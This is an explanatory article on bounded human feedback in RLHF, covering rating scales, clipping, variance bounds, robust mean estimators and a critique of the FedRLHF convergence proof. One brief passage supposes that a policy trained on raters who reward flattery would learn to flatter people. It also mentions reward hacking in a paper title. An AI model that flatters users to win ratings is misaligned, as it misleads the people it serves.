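# Bounded Human Feedback in Learning from People

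## What it means to bound human feedback

Many machine-learning systems learn partly from people's opinions of what they do. A person watches a robot arm reach for a button and clicks "good" or "bad", or reads two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one, and a training program then adjusts the system to do more of what people liked. Human feedback means any such signal, and a rater is anyone who gives it, whether a paid labeller or an ordinary user. Bounding human feedback means limiting how large any single signal can be once it is converted to a number. Theorists assume such a limit when they want to prove that training ends up close to a good result. Engineers enforce one in code or through the design of the rating form. A limit that holds in practice keeps one furious or careless rater from having too much influence on the system. Ratings within the limit may still be wrong, as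 when someone gives every mediocre answer four out of five.

### Ratings, comparisons and rewards

A rating is a number given to one piece of behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A thumbs up or down is a rating with only two values. In a comparison, a person sees answers side by side and picks the better one. Some interfaces also let the person indicate how much better it is. An early one at the AI company Anthropic had an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one answer at each end and no midpoint for a tie. The reward model trained on those judgements used only which answer was preferred. Lambert reports that most developers of language models train on comparisons and often keep ratings as side information.

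The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The state is the situation the system faces, which for a thermostat is the room temperature. The action is what the system does, here turning the heater on or off. The reward is the number that training tries to increase, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training changes this rule. For a chatbot, the state is usually the user's prompt and the action is the complete answer, so papers on language models often write x and y where the older literature writes s and a.

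Anyone can write down the thermostat's reward. Nobody knows how to write one down for a tactful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by estimating the reward from people's judgements. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps, which developers often repeat in a loop:

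1. Raters judge samples of the system's output. Casper and colleagues write each judgement as a function of the person, the example and random noise, so the same person may judge the same example differently on another day.
2. Developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts the reward people would give. It can then score far more answers than any group of raters could read.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its answers score well with the reward model.

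For a language model, this process starts from a network that can already follow instructions. To train InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage. In that stage, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from.

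RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, and AI judges supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Comparisons need one more piece of machinery, because "A beat B" is not a reward. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has an underlying reward r and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

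P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic, or sigmoid, function σ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better answer about a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding ten to both rewards does not change the probabilities. To train a reward model, developers search for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the formula itself does not stop those scores from growing very large.

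### How one rating moves the policy

A policy in a modern system is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family behind most RLHF, change the parameters by multiplying a direction by a score. In the simplest case, where the score is the human feedback itself, the update for one action is

change in θ = α · H(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

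Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make this action more likely. H(s,a) is the number the person gave. A positive number moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The step size α is a small constant chosen in advance.

The feedback is a multiplier, so an extreme rating causes an equally extreme update. For example, COACH, an algorithm for teaching robots and other agents, puts the person's rating directly into this formula. In one study, users could answer −1, +1 or +4, and a +4 moved the parameters four times as far as a +1 would have for the same action.

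Suppose ratings have no limit, and a batch holds 63 ratings of 1 and one of 1,000, perhaps entered by mistake. If the directions are about equally long, the outlier supplies 94% of the total push. To make updates less noisy, practitioners often subtract a baseline, such as the batch average, so that training reinforces only answers that beat the average. The average here is about 16.6, so the outlier still counts for about 983, but each of the 63 answers that people mildly liked now scores about −15.6, and training discourages them.

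### The assumption in symbols

Theorists rule out the slipped finger with one line:

|H(s,a)| ≤ H_max for every state s and every action a

H_max, the feedback bound, is the largest absolute value that one piece of numeric feedback can take. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for a method that trains on many users' devices without collecting their feedback centrally. *M3HF* (2025), a paper on teams of learning agents, similarly puts a single limit on all rewards, including the noisy ones derived from human feedback, and describes this assumption as standard.

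The inequality only requires H_max to be finite and fixed, so it can be 1, 10 or a million. Its size matters only in relation to how heavily the system weighs the feedback. Fan and colleagues add human feedback H, with a weight λ, to the environment's reward R⁰, so the total is R⁰ + λH. Ratings of up to 10 with a weight of 0.1 can then change the total as much as ratings of up to 1 with a weight of 1. The inequality also has no term for the right rating, so a rater who likes the wrong things satisfies it as easily as a good one.

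A choice between two answers has no size to limit, so theorists instead limit the underlying reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), for instance, assumes that this reward lies between 0 and 1.

### Five things that go under one name

People use "bounded feedback" for at least five different things, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another.

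- A theorist assumes a limit in a proof, as above.
- A rating form permits only certain values, such as 1 to 5.
- Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself.
- Squashing passes all values through a smooth curve that levels off, such as a sigmoid.
- Curation is the choice of raters, rules and examples so that the feedback used in training is more consistent.

A single rating can show where each one acts. A company is training a chatbot, and a rater has just read a rude answer that made her angry.

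The company began curating its feedback before the rater started work. It hired her because her trial judgements matched those of its own researchers, and it gave her written rules about what counts as rude. OpenAI chose raters in roughly this way for InstructGPT, and Casper and colleagues describe this as a clear selection effect in the data. Curation probably makes her more like her colleagues, but it would not stop her from typing −50 if the page let her enter any number.

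The page has only five buttons, so she clicks 1. A form's range and labels are design decisions that affect the answers people give. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 online workers judge short clips of a robot pressing a button. Half the workers chose "good" or "bad", and half gave a number from 0 to 10. The scale had no negative numbers because a minus sign encourages people to sort everything into good and bad. The researchers also showed all the clips twice without telling the workers. Every answer was within its permitted range, but people did not always repeat their earlier judgement. Those with two buttons did so 76.3% of the time, while those using the eleven-point scale gave exactly the same score 25.2% of the time (77.7% if a gap of up to two points counts as a match).

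The company may then curate her feedback a second time. If several other raters found the answer polite, it might throw her rating out or ask for another opinion. Suppose it keeps her rating, and she gave a different answer to the same prompt a 4. The company then turns the two ratings into a comparison, "the second answer beat the first", which leaves out whatever strength of feeling the form let her express.

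The comparison is used to train the reward model, along with thousands of others. Weeks later, the policy produces a new answer, even ruder than the one she read, and the reward model gives it a score of −14.2. The five-button form limited what went into the reward model, but the scores that come out are on a different scale, usually with no minimum or maximum. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, identifies noisy or outlying rewards as a source of unstable training when rewards are unbounded.

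Clipping and squashing act between the reward model and the update. With a limit of 5, clipping turns both −14.2 and −6 into −5, so training treats a bad answer and a much worse one the same, and it leaves −3 unchanged. A squashing curve with the same limit (five times the hyperbolic tangent of a fifth of the score) turns these scores into about −4.97, −4.17 and −2.69. This preserves their order but also shrinks ordinary scores a little. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tests both a hard ceiling and a family of sigmoid-like curves. Both methods limit the model's estimate of what people like the rater would say and leave her own ratings unchanged. Systems that feed ratings straight into the update, as COACH does, can apply the same operations to the ratings themselves.

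The theorist's assumption describes the numbers that reach the update and does not change them at any point along this route. Whether it is true depends on what the engineers built. A five-button form makes it true for raw ratings, and clipping makes it true for whatever values the engineer clips.

Curating feedback for consistency does not by itself bound it. If raters may type any number and a company keeps only those who agree with one another, the remaining raters could all agree on 1,000. Their ratings would be consistent because they are close to each other, but the feedback bound limits how far ratings can be from zero. In one experiment, Fan and colleagues satisfy their assumption by confining simulated feedback to the range from −1 to 1, and they call this similar to the way systems like ChatGPT curate feedback for consistency. Such systems may well have numeric limits, but curation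 for consistency is not evidence of one.

### Limits on other things

Several other techniques sound like bounded feedback and limit something else.

Gradient clipping shortens the whole update when it exceeds a chosen length, whatever made it long. In the batch with the mistyped rating, the clipped step would be short but would still point almost entirely where the outlier pushed it. Clipping that rating before computing the update would have given the other 63 ratings more influence over the step's direction.

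Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, takes several steps on the same batch of answers. After each step it compares the probability the policy now gives an answer with the probability when the answer was sampled. Once that ratio has moved outside a narrow band around 1 in the direction the reward favours, the algorithm stops pushing it further. This "clipping" restrains how far the policy drifts on one batch. The algorithm multiplies the ratio by the reward minus a baseline, and does not clip the reward itself. On the first step with a fresh batch the ratio is exactly 1, so an extreme reward has its full effect on the update. Some developers also clip a ratio inside the KL penalty. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), this reduces sampling noise but leaves a mismatch with the intended objective that more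 data does not remove.

Finally, bounded rationality is a term from economics and psychology for the fact that people decide with limited time, information and mental effort. It helps explain why feedback goes wrong. Casper and colleagues list tired, hurried and inattentive raters among the sources of bad data. But the term describes limits on the rater's judgement, which are the same whether the rater picks from five buttons or fills in an open box.

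## How limiting the range limits the variance

Ratings that cannot go far cannot vary much. Variance is the average squared distance of a random quantity from its mean, and if every rating lies between a and b, the variance is at most

(b − a)² / 4

Ratings between a and b have a variance of at most (b − a)²/4, a result known as Popoviciu's inequality. No rating is further than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint of the range, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most (b − a)²/4. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it cannot be larger than this because the average squared distance is smallest when measured from the mean.

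When ratings run from 1 to 5, their variance is at most 4, and it reaches 4 only if half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5. If the average μ is known, the variance is at most (b − μ)(μ − a), where a and b are the lowest and highest possible ratings, and this maximum is smaller unless μ is midway between them. If an answer averages 4.5, most of its ratings must be near 5, so their variance is at most (5 − 4.5)(4.5 − 1) = 1.75.

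### How many ratings are enough

Averaging n independent ratings divides the variance by n. Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a statement about the chance of a bad average. For independent ratings between a and b with true mean μ,

P(the average misses μ by ε or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²)

If δ is the chance of a miss that someone is willing to accept, rearranging gives the number of ratings:

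n ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If ratings lie between −1 and 1, the formula gives 4 × 3.689 / 0.02 = 737.8, so 738 ratings are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only about doubles the requirement, to 1,521 ratings, but halving the error to 0.05 at 95% confidence quadruples it, to 2,952.

The figure of 738 covers even the worst pattern of ratings in the range. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the usual normal approximation suggests that about 96 would be enough. But the inequality requires independent ratings, and 738 ratings from one person mostly reflect that person's views. It also applies only to these raters' long-run average. If they all add half a point for a confident tone, 738 ratings will estimate the inflated average to within 0.1.

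### Dividing every rating by 50

Suppose a form accepts ratings from −50 to 50. Dividing them all by 50 brings them into the range from −1 to 1 and cuts the largest possible variance from 2,500 to 1. Reaching an accuracy of 0.1 requires about 1.84 million ratings on the old scale and 738 on the new one.

Dividing the ratings doesn't help, though, because it shrinks the noise and the differences between answers by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged. An error of 0.1 on the new scale is an error of 5 on the old one, and the formula gives 738 ratings for that accuracy on either scale. Similarly, dividing the batch with the mistyped 1,000 by 1,000 makes every rating at most 1 but leaves the outlier's share of the push unchanged.

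The number of ratings needed to order two answers depends on the range relative to the difference between their average ratings. If the averages differ by 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1, estimating each to within 0.1 puts the answers in the right order. Doing so with at least 90% confidence takes 738 ratings of each answer. If the averages differ by 0.02, it takes 73,778 ratings of each.

Unlike division, clipping shortens the range without shrinking the differences between ordinary ratings, so fewer ratings are needed. Suppose a form accepts anything from −5 to 5, but most ratings fall between −1 and 1. Clipping to the narrower range cuts the number of ratings needed in the worst case for an accuracy of 0.1 from 18,445 to 738. It also discards any information about how far ratings fell outside that range.

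Dividing the feedback by 50 changes the outcome when training combines it with another term, such as the environment's reward or a KL penalty. The feedback then counts a fiftieth as much as before, unless someone adjusts the weights to compensate.

### From ratings to policy updates

Statisticians call ∇ log π(a|s), the direction in a policy-gradient update, the score function, which is unrelated to the scores a reward model gives. If its length never exceeds S and no rating H exceeds H_max, then the length of the product H · ∇ log π is at most H_max · S, and its second moment, or average squared length, is at most H_max² · S². *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) makes both assumptions and derives a limit on the gradient estimate from them. Proofs about federated training usually state limits on the gradient and its noise outright, as constants G and σ.

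S is easy to find for the simplest kind of policy, a tabular softmax policy, which keeps a separate adjustable number for every answer to every prompt. The average squared length of its score function is at most 1 − 1/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible answers, so ratings between −1 and 1 give a second moment below 1. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this fact for training that adds random noise to protect people's privacy. Leaving out the privacy noise and a regularisation term, its bound on the sampling noise is 8R²/m, where R is the limit on rewards and m is the number of sampled answers. Doubling R therefore requires four times as many sampled answers to keep this bound the same.

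The score function of a large neural network may have no maximum length, and *TIC-GRPO* (Pang, Luo and Jin, 2025) does not assume one. The paper studies Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. It assumes that the score function changes at a rate of at most L as the parameters change. For a single token (a word or piece of a word) drawn from the policy, this alone keeps the average squared length of the score function below 2L · ln|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The argument still requires a limit on rewards, and when they lie between −R and R, the updates have a second moment proportional to R².

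In tasks with many steps, the total reward can be large even when the limit on each reward is small. Training usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so rewards of at most 1 can add up to as much as 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

The second moment determines how large a step training can safely take. Let J be the average reward the policy earns, ∇J its true gradient, C a limit on how sharply that gradient can change, and M the second moment of the noisy estimate. One update with step size α changes J, on average, by at least

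α · ‖∇J‖² − ½ · C · α² · M

The first term is the progress, and the second is the most that curvature can subtract from it. Halving the step halves the first term and quarters the second, so a small enough step always helps on average. The largest step with guaranteed progress is 2‖∇J‖² / (C · M). In the batch with the mistyped 1,000, the average squared rating is 15,626. Clipping at 5 reduces it to 1.375, which makes this maximum step about 11,000 times as large for a true gradient of the same length.

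Adding up these changes over N updates gives a limit on the average squared gradient, which is zero at a policy that no small change would improve:

average ‖∇J‖² ≤ (J* − J₀) / (αN) + ½ · C · α · M

Here J₀ is the starting value of J, and J* is its best attainable value. More training shrinks only the first term, so a constant step size leaves an error proportional to M. The main theorem of Pang and colleagues has the same form. It covers step sizes up to 1/(128RLK), where K is the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling policy, so doubling the reward limit halves the largest step size it covers.

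*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes how training with a fixed step size approaches the optimum quickly, then stalls at some distance from it because of the noise. People often respond by choosing a smaller step and continuing.

The leftover term is an upper limit, and some systems do better. *Small steps no more* (2025) reports that stochastic gradient bandits, which choose repeatedly from a fixed list of actions, converge to the best policy at any learning rate. This is possible partly because the noise can fade by itself. As a softmax policy settles on a single action, the average squared length of its score function falls towards zero, and M falls with it.

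Dividing the rewards by 50 gains nothing, as these formulas confirm. C and J* − J₀ shrink by a factor of 50, and M shrinks by a factor of 2,500. With the best choice of α, the limit on the average squared gradient is √(2(J* − J₀) · C · M / N), which shrinks by a factor of 2,500. The squared gradient itself shrinks by the same factor, so the limit is no tighter relative to it. Multiplying α by 50 to compensate gives exactly the same updates as before.

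### What a cut-off costs

If raters can enter any number, someone has to choose a cut-off for extreme ratings. A lower cut-off removes more noise but also changes the average more. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, analyze this trade-off for a rule that sets every value beyond B to zero. They assume only that the average squared rating is at most some number u.

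The bias comes from the ratings the rule sets to zero. Any rating X larger than B in absolute value satisfies |X| ≤ X²/B, so these ratings contribute at most u/B to the average. Clipping them to ±B instead removes only the excess |X| − B, which is at most X²/(4B), so the bias is at most u/(4B).

The sampling error has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the n remaining values misses its own mean, in a given direction, by no more than

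√(2u · ln(1/δ) / n) + B · ln(1/δ) / (3n)

Only the second part depends on B. A higher cut-off raises it and lowers the bias, and the two are equal at B = √(3un / ln(1/δ)). Bubeck and colleagues use nearly the same value without the 3:

B = √(un / ln(1/δ))

At this cut-off, the bias and both parts of the sampling error are proportional to √(u · ln(1/δ) / n). The cut-off grows with the square root of the number of ratings, so it doubles when there are four times as many ratings. If the cut-off is instead fixed at 5, collecting more ratings doesn't reduce the bias.

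Suppose that 99 in 100 users rate an answer 1, and one in 100 rates it −150 because it gave them dangerous medical advice. The true average is −0.51 and the average squared rating is about 226. For 100 ratings, with a 2.5% chance of a miss in each direction, the formula gives a cut-off of 78. The table shows the exact results of clipping at 78, clipping at 5, and not clipping. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so it includes both bias and sampling noise.

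| Cut-off | Long-run average after clipping | Bias | Typical error, 100 ratings | Typical error, 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 78 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 1.07 | 0.76 |
| None | −0.51 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.48 |

With 100 ratings, the middle row is best. With 1,000, the formula gives a cut-off of 248, which is larger than any rating, and not clipping is indeed best. Clipping at 5 gives by far the steadiest average, but that average has the wrong sign, so training on it would reinforce an answer that does more harm than good by the users' own account.

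Now suppose the −150s were typing errors by people who meant 1. The intended average is then 1. Clipping at 5 gives an average that is off by 0.06, and leaving the data alone gives one that is off by 1.51. The ratings are the same in both cases, so u is the same and the formula gives the same cut-off. Someone has to find out why the extreme ratings are there, because the variance can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

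Bubeck and colleagues name two more weaknesses of the rule. It requires knowing a value for u in advance, and it measures distance from zero, which is an arbitrary reference point. If the form had used 1,000 as its neutral point, a cut-off of 78 would have erased every rating.

### Learning without a bound

Nearly everything above requires a finite variance or second moment, and bounding the ratings is only one way to ensure that. A normal distribution, for example, has no largest value but has finite variance. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) assumes that the variance of the gradient estimate stays below a fixed number for every policy.

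Finite variance is also the usual condition in stochastic approximation, the theory of reaching a target through a series of noisy corrections. If the step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum is infinite, so the process can get from any starting point to any target. The squares of the step sizes add up to about 1.64, so if the noise in each correction is independent and has variance σ², the noise contributes a total variance of at most about 1.64σ². This limit holds even if a single correction can be arbitrarily large, as long as σ² is finite.

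Bounding the range does make the plain average reliable at high confidence. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, compare this with the case where the data are only known to have finite variance. The plain average's only general guarantee is then Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of missing the true mean by ε or more to σ²/(nε²). Lugosi and Mendelson point out that this limit is nearly tight for some distributions. Two other ways of averaging do much better at high confidence in this case.

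The median of means splits the ratings into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. In the batch with the mistyped 1,000, eight groups of eight give seven averages of 1 and one of about 126, so the result is 1, compared with 16.6 for the plain average.

The plain average is the number y at which the differences X − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator, named after the statistician Olivier Catoni, also looks for a y that makes a sum zero, but it first multiplies each difference by a small constant and passes it through a function that grows very slowly. The function is ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and the mirror image for negative x. It leaves an input of 0.1 at about 0.1 but reduces an input of 100 to about 8.5, so a large outlier still affects the result, but much less than it affects the plain average.

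The theorems that Lugosi and Mendelson review can be used to calculate how many ratings guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The table sets the variance limit at 1, the largest variance that ratings between −1 and 1 can have.

| Method | Assumption | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Every rating between −1 and 1 | 738 | 1,521 |
| Plain average | Variance at most 1 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
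| Median of means | Variance at most 1 | 9,600 | 22,400 |
| Catoni's estimator | Variance at most 1 | 746 | 1,536 |

Catoni's estimator needs only about 1% more ratings than the bounded case, and it puts no limit on the size of a rating. So the bound is little more than a convenience when estimating an average. The median of means has a much weaker guarantee than the plain average at 95% confidence, and becomes better only when the required confidence is very high. Such high confidence is often needed, because a company that compares 1,000 answers at 95% confidence each should be prepared for 50 wrong averages.

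Both alternatives require the user to choose the confidence level beforehand. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that this is unavoidable when the variance is known only to be finite, because no single estimator then performs this well at every confidence level. The version of Catoni's estimator in the table also needs an upper limit on the variance in advance, and it has to keep every rating in memory, whereas a truncated mean needs only a running total.

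They also analyse a form of clipping that needs neither u nor a neutral point. It uses half of the ratings to find cut-offs near the two ends of the distribution, then clips and averages the other half. With 1,000 ratings in each half and 95% confidence, the cut-offs leave about 2.7% of the ratings beyond each end. In the medical example, this would almost certainly turn every −150 into a 1. With 10,000 ratings in each half, the share falls to 0.27% and the complaints stay at −150. The theorem allows for the error in the smaller sample because its error bound is proportional to the standard deviation, which is 15 here.

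No method can remove all of this error. In a sample of 100 users, there is a 37% chance that nobody received the dangerous advice, and the ratings then look like those of a harmless answer. Lugosi and Mendelson use the same idea to prove that no estimator can do much better than Catoni's across all distributions with a given variance. They take two distributions whose values are almost always zero and that differ only in the sign of one rare, large value, so no estimator can distinguish them from a sample that lacks that value.

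Bubeck and colleagues applied these estimators to learning. A system chooses repeatedly from a list of actions and sees a reward for each choice, and its regret is the reward it loses by not always picking the best action. With bounded rewards, the regret grows in proportion to ln(n)/Δ for each inferior action, where n is now the number of choices and Δ is how much worse the action is. They got the same order of growth for rewards that have finite variance but need not be bounded, by replacing the plain average with a truncated mean, the median of means or Catoni's estimator. Earlier work that kept the plain average for heavy-tailed rewards had guaranteed only regret that grows as a power of n, which is far faster. The proofs by Bubeck and colleagues require independent rewards for each action, which would not hold if a rater's mood affected a whole afternoon of ratings.

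In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are frequent enough to dominate averages, and in the worst cases the variance is infinite. Learning is then still possible but slower. For example, if the average of X² is infinite but the average of |X| to the power 1.5 is finite, halving the error takes eight times as many ratings instead of four. The 1/Δ in the regret becomes 1/Δ², so an action that is worse by 0.1 adds regret on the order of 100 instead of 10. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Their guarantees for infinite variance cover the truncated mean and the median of means but not Catoni's estimator, which *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) later extended to such distributions.

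Policy gradients raise a further difficulty because they are vectors, or long lists of numbers, and have no obvious median. Lugosi and Mendelson mention five competing definitions of a median for vectors. *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) surveys several ways of extending robust averages to vectors. Interest in such methods has reached RLHF. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes reward-model scores among the quantities that can be heavy-tailed.

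## What the assumption does in published convergence proofs

A convergence guarantee is a theorem stating how close training gets to a target after a given number of steps, under listed assumptions. A limit on ratings is often one of those assumptions, and because it limits variance, it can be used to control noise in the proof. The proof for TIC-GRPO uses a reward limit this way. In FedRLHF, the method for training on many users' devices, Fan and colleagues limit the noise with a separate assumption and add the rating limit, H_max, afterwards as an extra error that the rest of their argument does not need. Proofs about COACH, the algorithm for teaching robots, state no limit on ratings and depend instead on what the ratings mean.

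### What FedRLHF assumes

FedRLHF has K users, called clients. In each round a server sends everyone the same policy. Each client takes τ training steps using its own feedback and returns only the change in the parameters. The server averages these changes, applies the average to the shared policy and starts the next round. Client k trains on the environment's reward plus its own feedback with weight λ:

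R_k(s,a) = R⁰_k(s,a) + λ · H_k(s,a)

The objective J is the discounted total of this combined reward, averaged over the clients, so J already includes the feedback.

Fan and colleagues make six assumptions:

1. The gradient of each client's objective changes at a rate of at most L as the parameters change. (The previous section called this limit C.)
2. The gradient is never longer than G.
3. The noisy gradient that a client computes from a batch has a variance of at most σ².
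4. The average squared length of that noisy gradient is at most M².
5. The squared gradient is at least 2μ times the policy's shortfall from the best policy, for some μ above zero. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition.
6. No rating is larger than H_max in absolute value.

The fourth assumption is redundant because it follows from the second and third with M² = G² + σ², and M does not appear in the proof.

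The fifth is much the strongest, because it means training can never get stuck at a poor policy. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it is strong for reinforcement learning. They argue that algorithms such as PPO make it more reasonable because their updates are smoother. But it fails even for a policy that chooses between two answers worth 1 and 0, with a single parameter θ and a probability p = σ(θ) of choosing the better one. The shortfall is 1 − p and the gradient is p(1 − p), so the condition requires

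2μ ≤ p²(1 − p)

The right-hand side approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so no positive μ works for every policy. If p stays between 1% and 99%, μ can be about 0.00005. L is about 0.096, so the ratio L/μ, which multiplies the feedback term in the theorem, is about 1,900.

### The theorem and its three error terms

With the step size η = 1/(Lτ), the main theorem states that after T rounds

E[J(θ*) − J(θ_avg)] ≤ (L/(μT)) · (J(θ*) − J(θ₀)) + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ) · λ · H_max

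Here θ* is the best policy, θ₀ is the starting policy, and θ_avg is the average of the parameters over all rounds. The first term is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, and the second to the number of clients. The third term depends on neither the number of rounds nor the number of clients. If L/μ is 100 and λH_max is 0.1, it stays at 10. Fan and colleagues interpret this term as evidence that feedback guides the policy while its influence stays under control.

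The best policy θ* is best by the raters' standard, since J includes their ratings. If raters reward flattery strongly enough, θ* flatters people, and the theorem still applies to it.

### Where the feedback term comes from

The proof begins by limiting how far a client can wander from the shared policy during its τ local steps. The average squared distance is at most η²τ²(G² + σ²). Next comes the improvement from one round, which has the same form as the inequality for a single update in the previous section, with progress minus a cost for noise:

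E[J(θ_{t+1})] ≥ J(θ_t) + ητ(1 − Lητ/2) · ‖∇J(θ_t)‖² − (Lη²τ²/(2K)) · (G² + σ²)

Fan and colleagues first use H_max under the heading "Accounting for human feedback". They say the ratings adjust the objective by λH_max in the worst case, and they subtract that amount from the right-hand side.

The PL condition then turns the inequality into a rule for the gap Δ between the current policy and the best one:

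E[Δ_{t+1}] ≤ (1 − μ/L) · Δ_t + (G² + σ²)/(2LK) + λH_max

With L/μ = 100 and λH_max = 0.1, each round removes 1% of the gap, and the last term adds 0.1. These changes balance when the gap is 10, so the 0.1 added per round becomes an error of 10 in the theorem.

This step is logically valid, because subtracting a positive number from a lower bound only weakens it. Without the step, the rest of the proof still works, and the theorem no longer needs its sixth assumption or its third error term. λH needs no separate term, because the gradient and noise in the inequality are those of J, which already includes it.

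Fan and colleagues remark that the assumption limits the variance that human feedback introduces. It does limit the variance of the ratings, which cannot exceed H_max², but the variance in the proof is σ², which the third assumption bounds regardless of H_max. If a company raises the limit on its rating form from 10 to 1,000 and nobody uses the new range, the third error term becomes 100 times as large, even though the ratings, gradients and noise, and therefore training, stay the same.

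A loss term for feedback would make some sense if the real goal were the environment's reward alone and the ratings were interference, though it would treat what people want as an error. Adding λH to the reward can change a policy's discounted total by at most λH_max/(1 − γ), so training on the combined reward could reduce the environment reward by up to twice that amount. This loss comes from optimizing a different goal, so it would arise once rather than accumulate over rounds.

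### A repaired version, and where H_max belongs in it

The proof has three other weak points unrelated to feedback. In one, Fan and colleagues drop a term for client drift on the grounds that η is small, then set η = 1/(Lτ). At that step size, the dropped term equals ‖∇J‖ · √(G² + σ²)/L, while the progress it would offset is ‖∇J‖²/L. The gradient's norm is never larger than G, so the dropped term is always at least as large as the progress. The term disappears only if each client takes a single step per round, because a client has not yet moved when it computes its first gradient.

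The proof also divides G² by the number of clients, which requires the clients' updates to average zero. The noise in the updates may average zero, but if the updates themselves did, the policy would never improve. If every client had the same environment and there were no noise, the updates would be identical, and their average would be as large as each one.

Finally, the proof bounds the average gap of the policies from all the rounds, but the theorem is about a single policy made by averaging their parameters. The two gaps can differ a lot. For example, the function −(y − sin x)² satisfies the PL condition and reaches its maximum of 0 at both (0, 0) and (π, 0), but equals −1 halfway between them. Choosing one round's policy at random avoids this problem.

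For one local step per round and independent noise, a standard argument repairs all three. The average of K noisy gradients has an average squared length of at most ‖∇J‖² + σ²/K. With η = 1/L, one round therefore improves J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L) − σ²/(2LK) on average, and the PL condition then gives

average gap ≤ (L/(μT)) · (J(θ*) − J(θ₀)) + σ²/(2μK)

This uses only the first, third and fifth assumptions. It contains neither G nor H_max.

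The size of the ratings still matters, because it affects σ². Consider a task with a single step, such as answering one prompt. The gradient estimate from one answer is (R⁰ + λH) · ∇log π. If the environment's reward is at most 1 in absolute value and the score function is never longer than S, a batch of m independent answers gives

σ² ≤ S² · (1 + λH_max)² / m

When λH_max is 0.1, this limit is 1.21 times what it would be without feedback. When λH_max is 1, it is 4 times as large, so a client needs four times as many answers to keep the noise limit the same. G and the usual limit on L both grow in proportion to 1 + λH_max. In this version, strong feedback makes training noisier, but more clients or larger batches can average the noise away, whereas no amount of data reduces the third term in the published theorem.

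H_max appears in one more result, about the difference between a client's own policy and the shared one. Fan and colleagues limit how much environment reward is lost when everyone uses the shared policy. Their limit multiplies a measure of the distance between the policies by

2√2 · (largest environment reward + λH_max) / (1 − γ)²

The proof uses the fact that the discounted total of the combined reward can't exceed the quantity in brackets divided by 1 − γ. Analyses of tasks with many steps normally use a feedback bound this way. But the result concerns only environment reward, so the largest environment reward would have been enough, and including λH_max again just makes the limit looser.

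### How weak the feedback has to be

A second theorem works out what is needed to bring the total error down to ε. Fan and colleagues allow each of the three terms a third of ε, which gives three conditions:

- T ≥ 3L(J(θ*) − J(θ₀)) / (με)
- K ≥ 3(G² + σ²) / (2με)
- λH_max ≤ με / (3L)

Halving ε doubles the number of rounds and the number of clients, so it quadruples the total number of samples, counted in the proof as K × T. Increases like these are normal when more accuracy is required. The count includes only one sample per client per round, although each client takes τ steps and uses a batch for each.

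The third condition is different because it restricts the goal. If L/μ is 100, λH_max can be at most about 0.0033 for an error of 1 and about 0.00033 for an error of 0.1. A more accurate result therefore requires giving people's ratings less weight, and that weight approaches zero as the error does.

A company could discard the ratings and find the best policy for the environment's reward alone. Since feedback changes any policy's total by at most λH_max/(1 − γ), this policy would fall short of the best policy for the combined reward by at most 2λH_max/(1 − γ). In the table, λH_max is 0.1.

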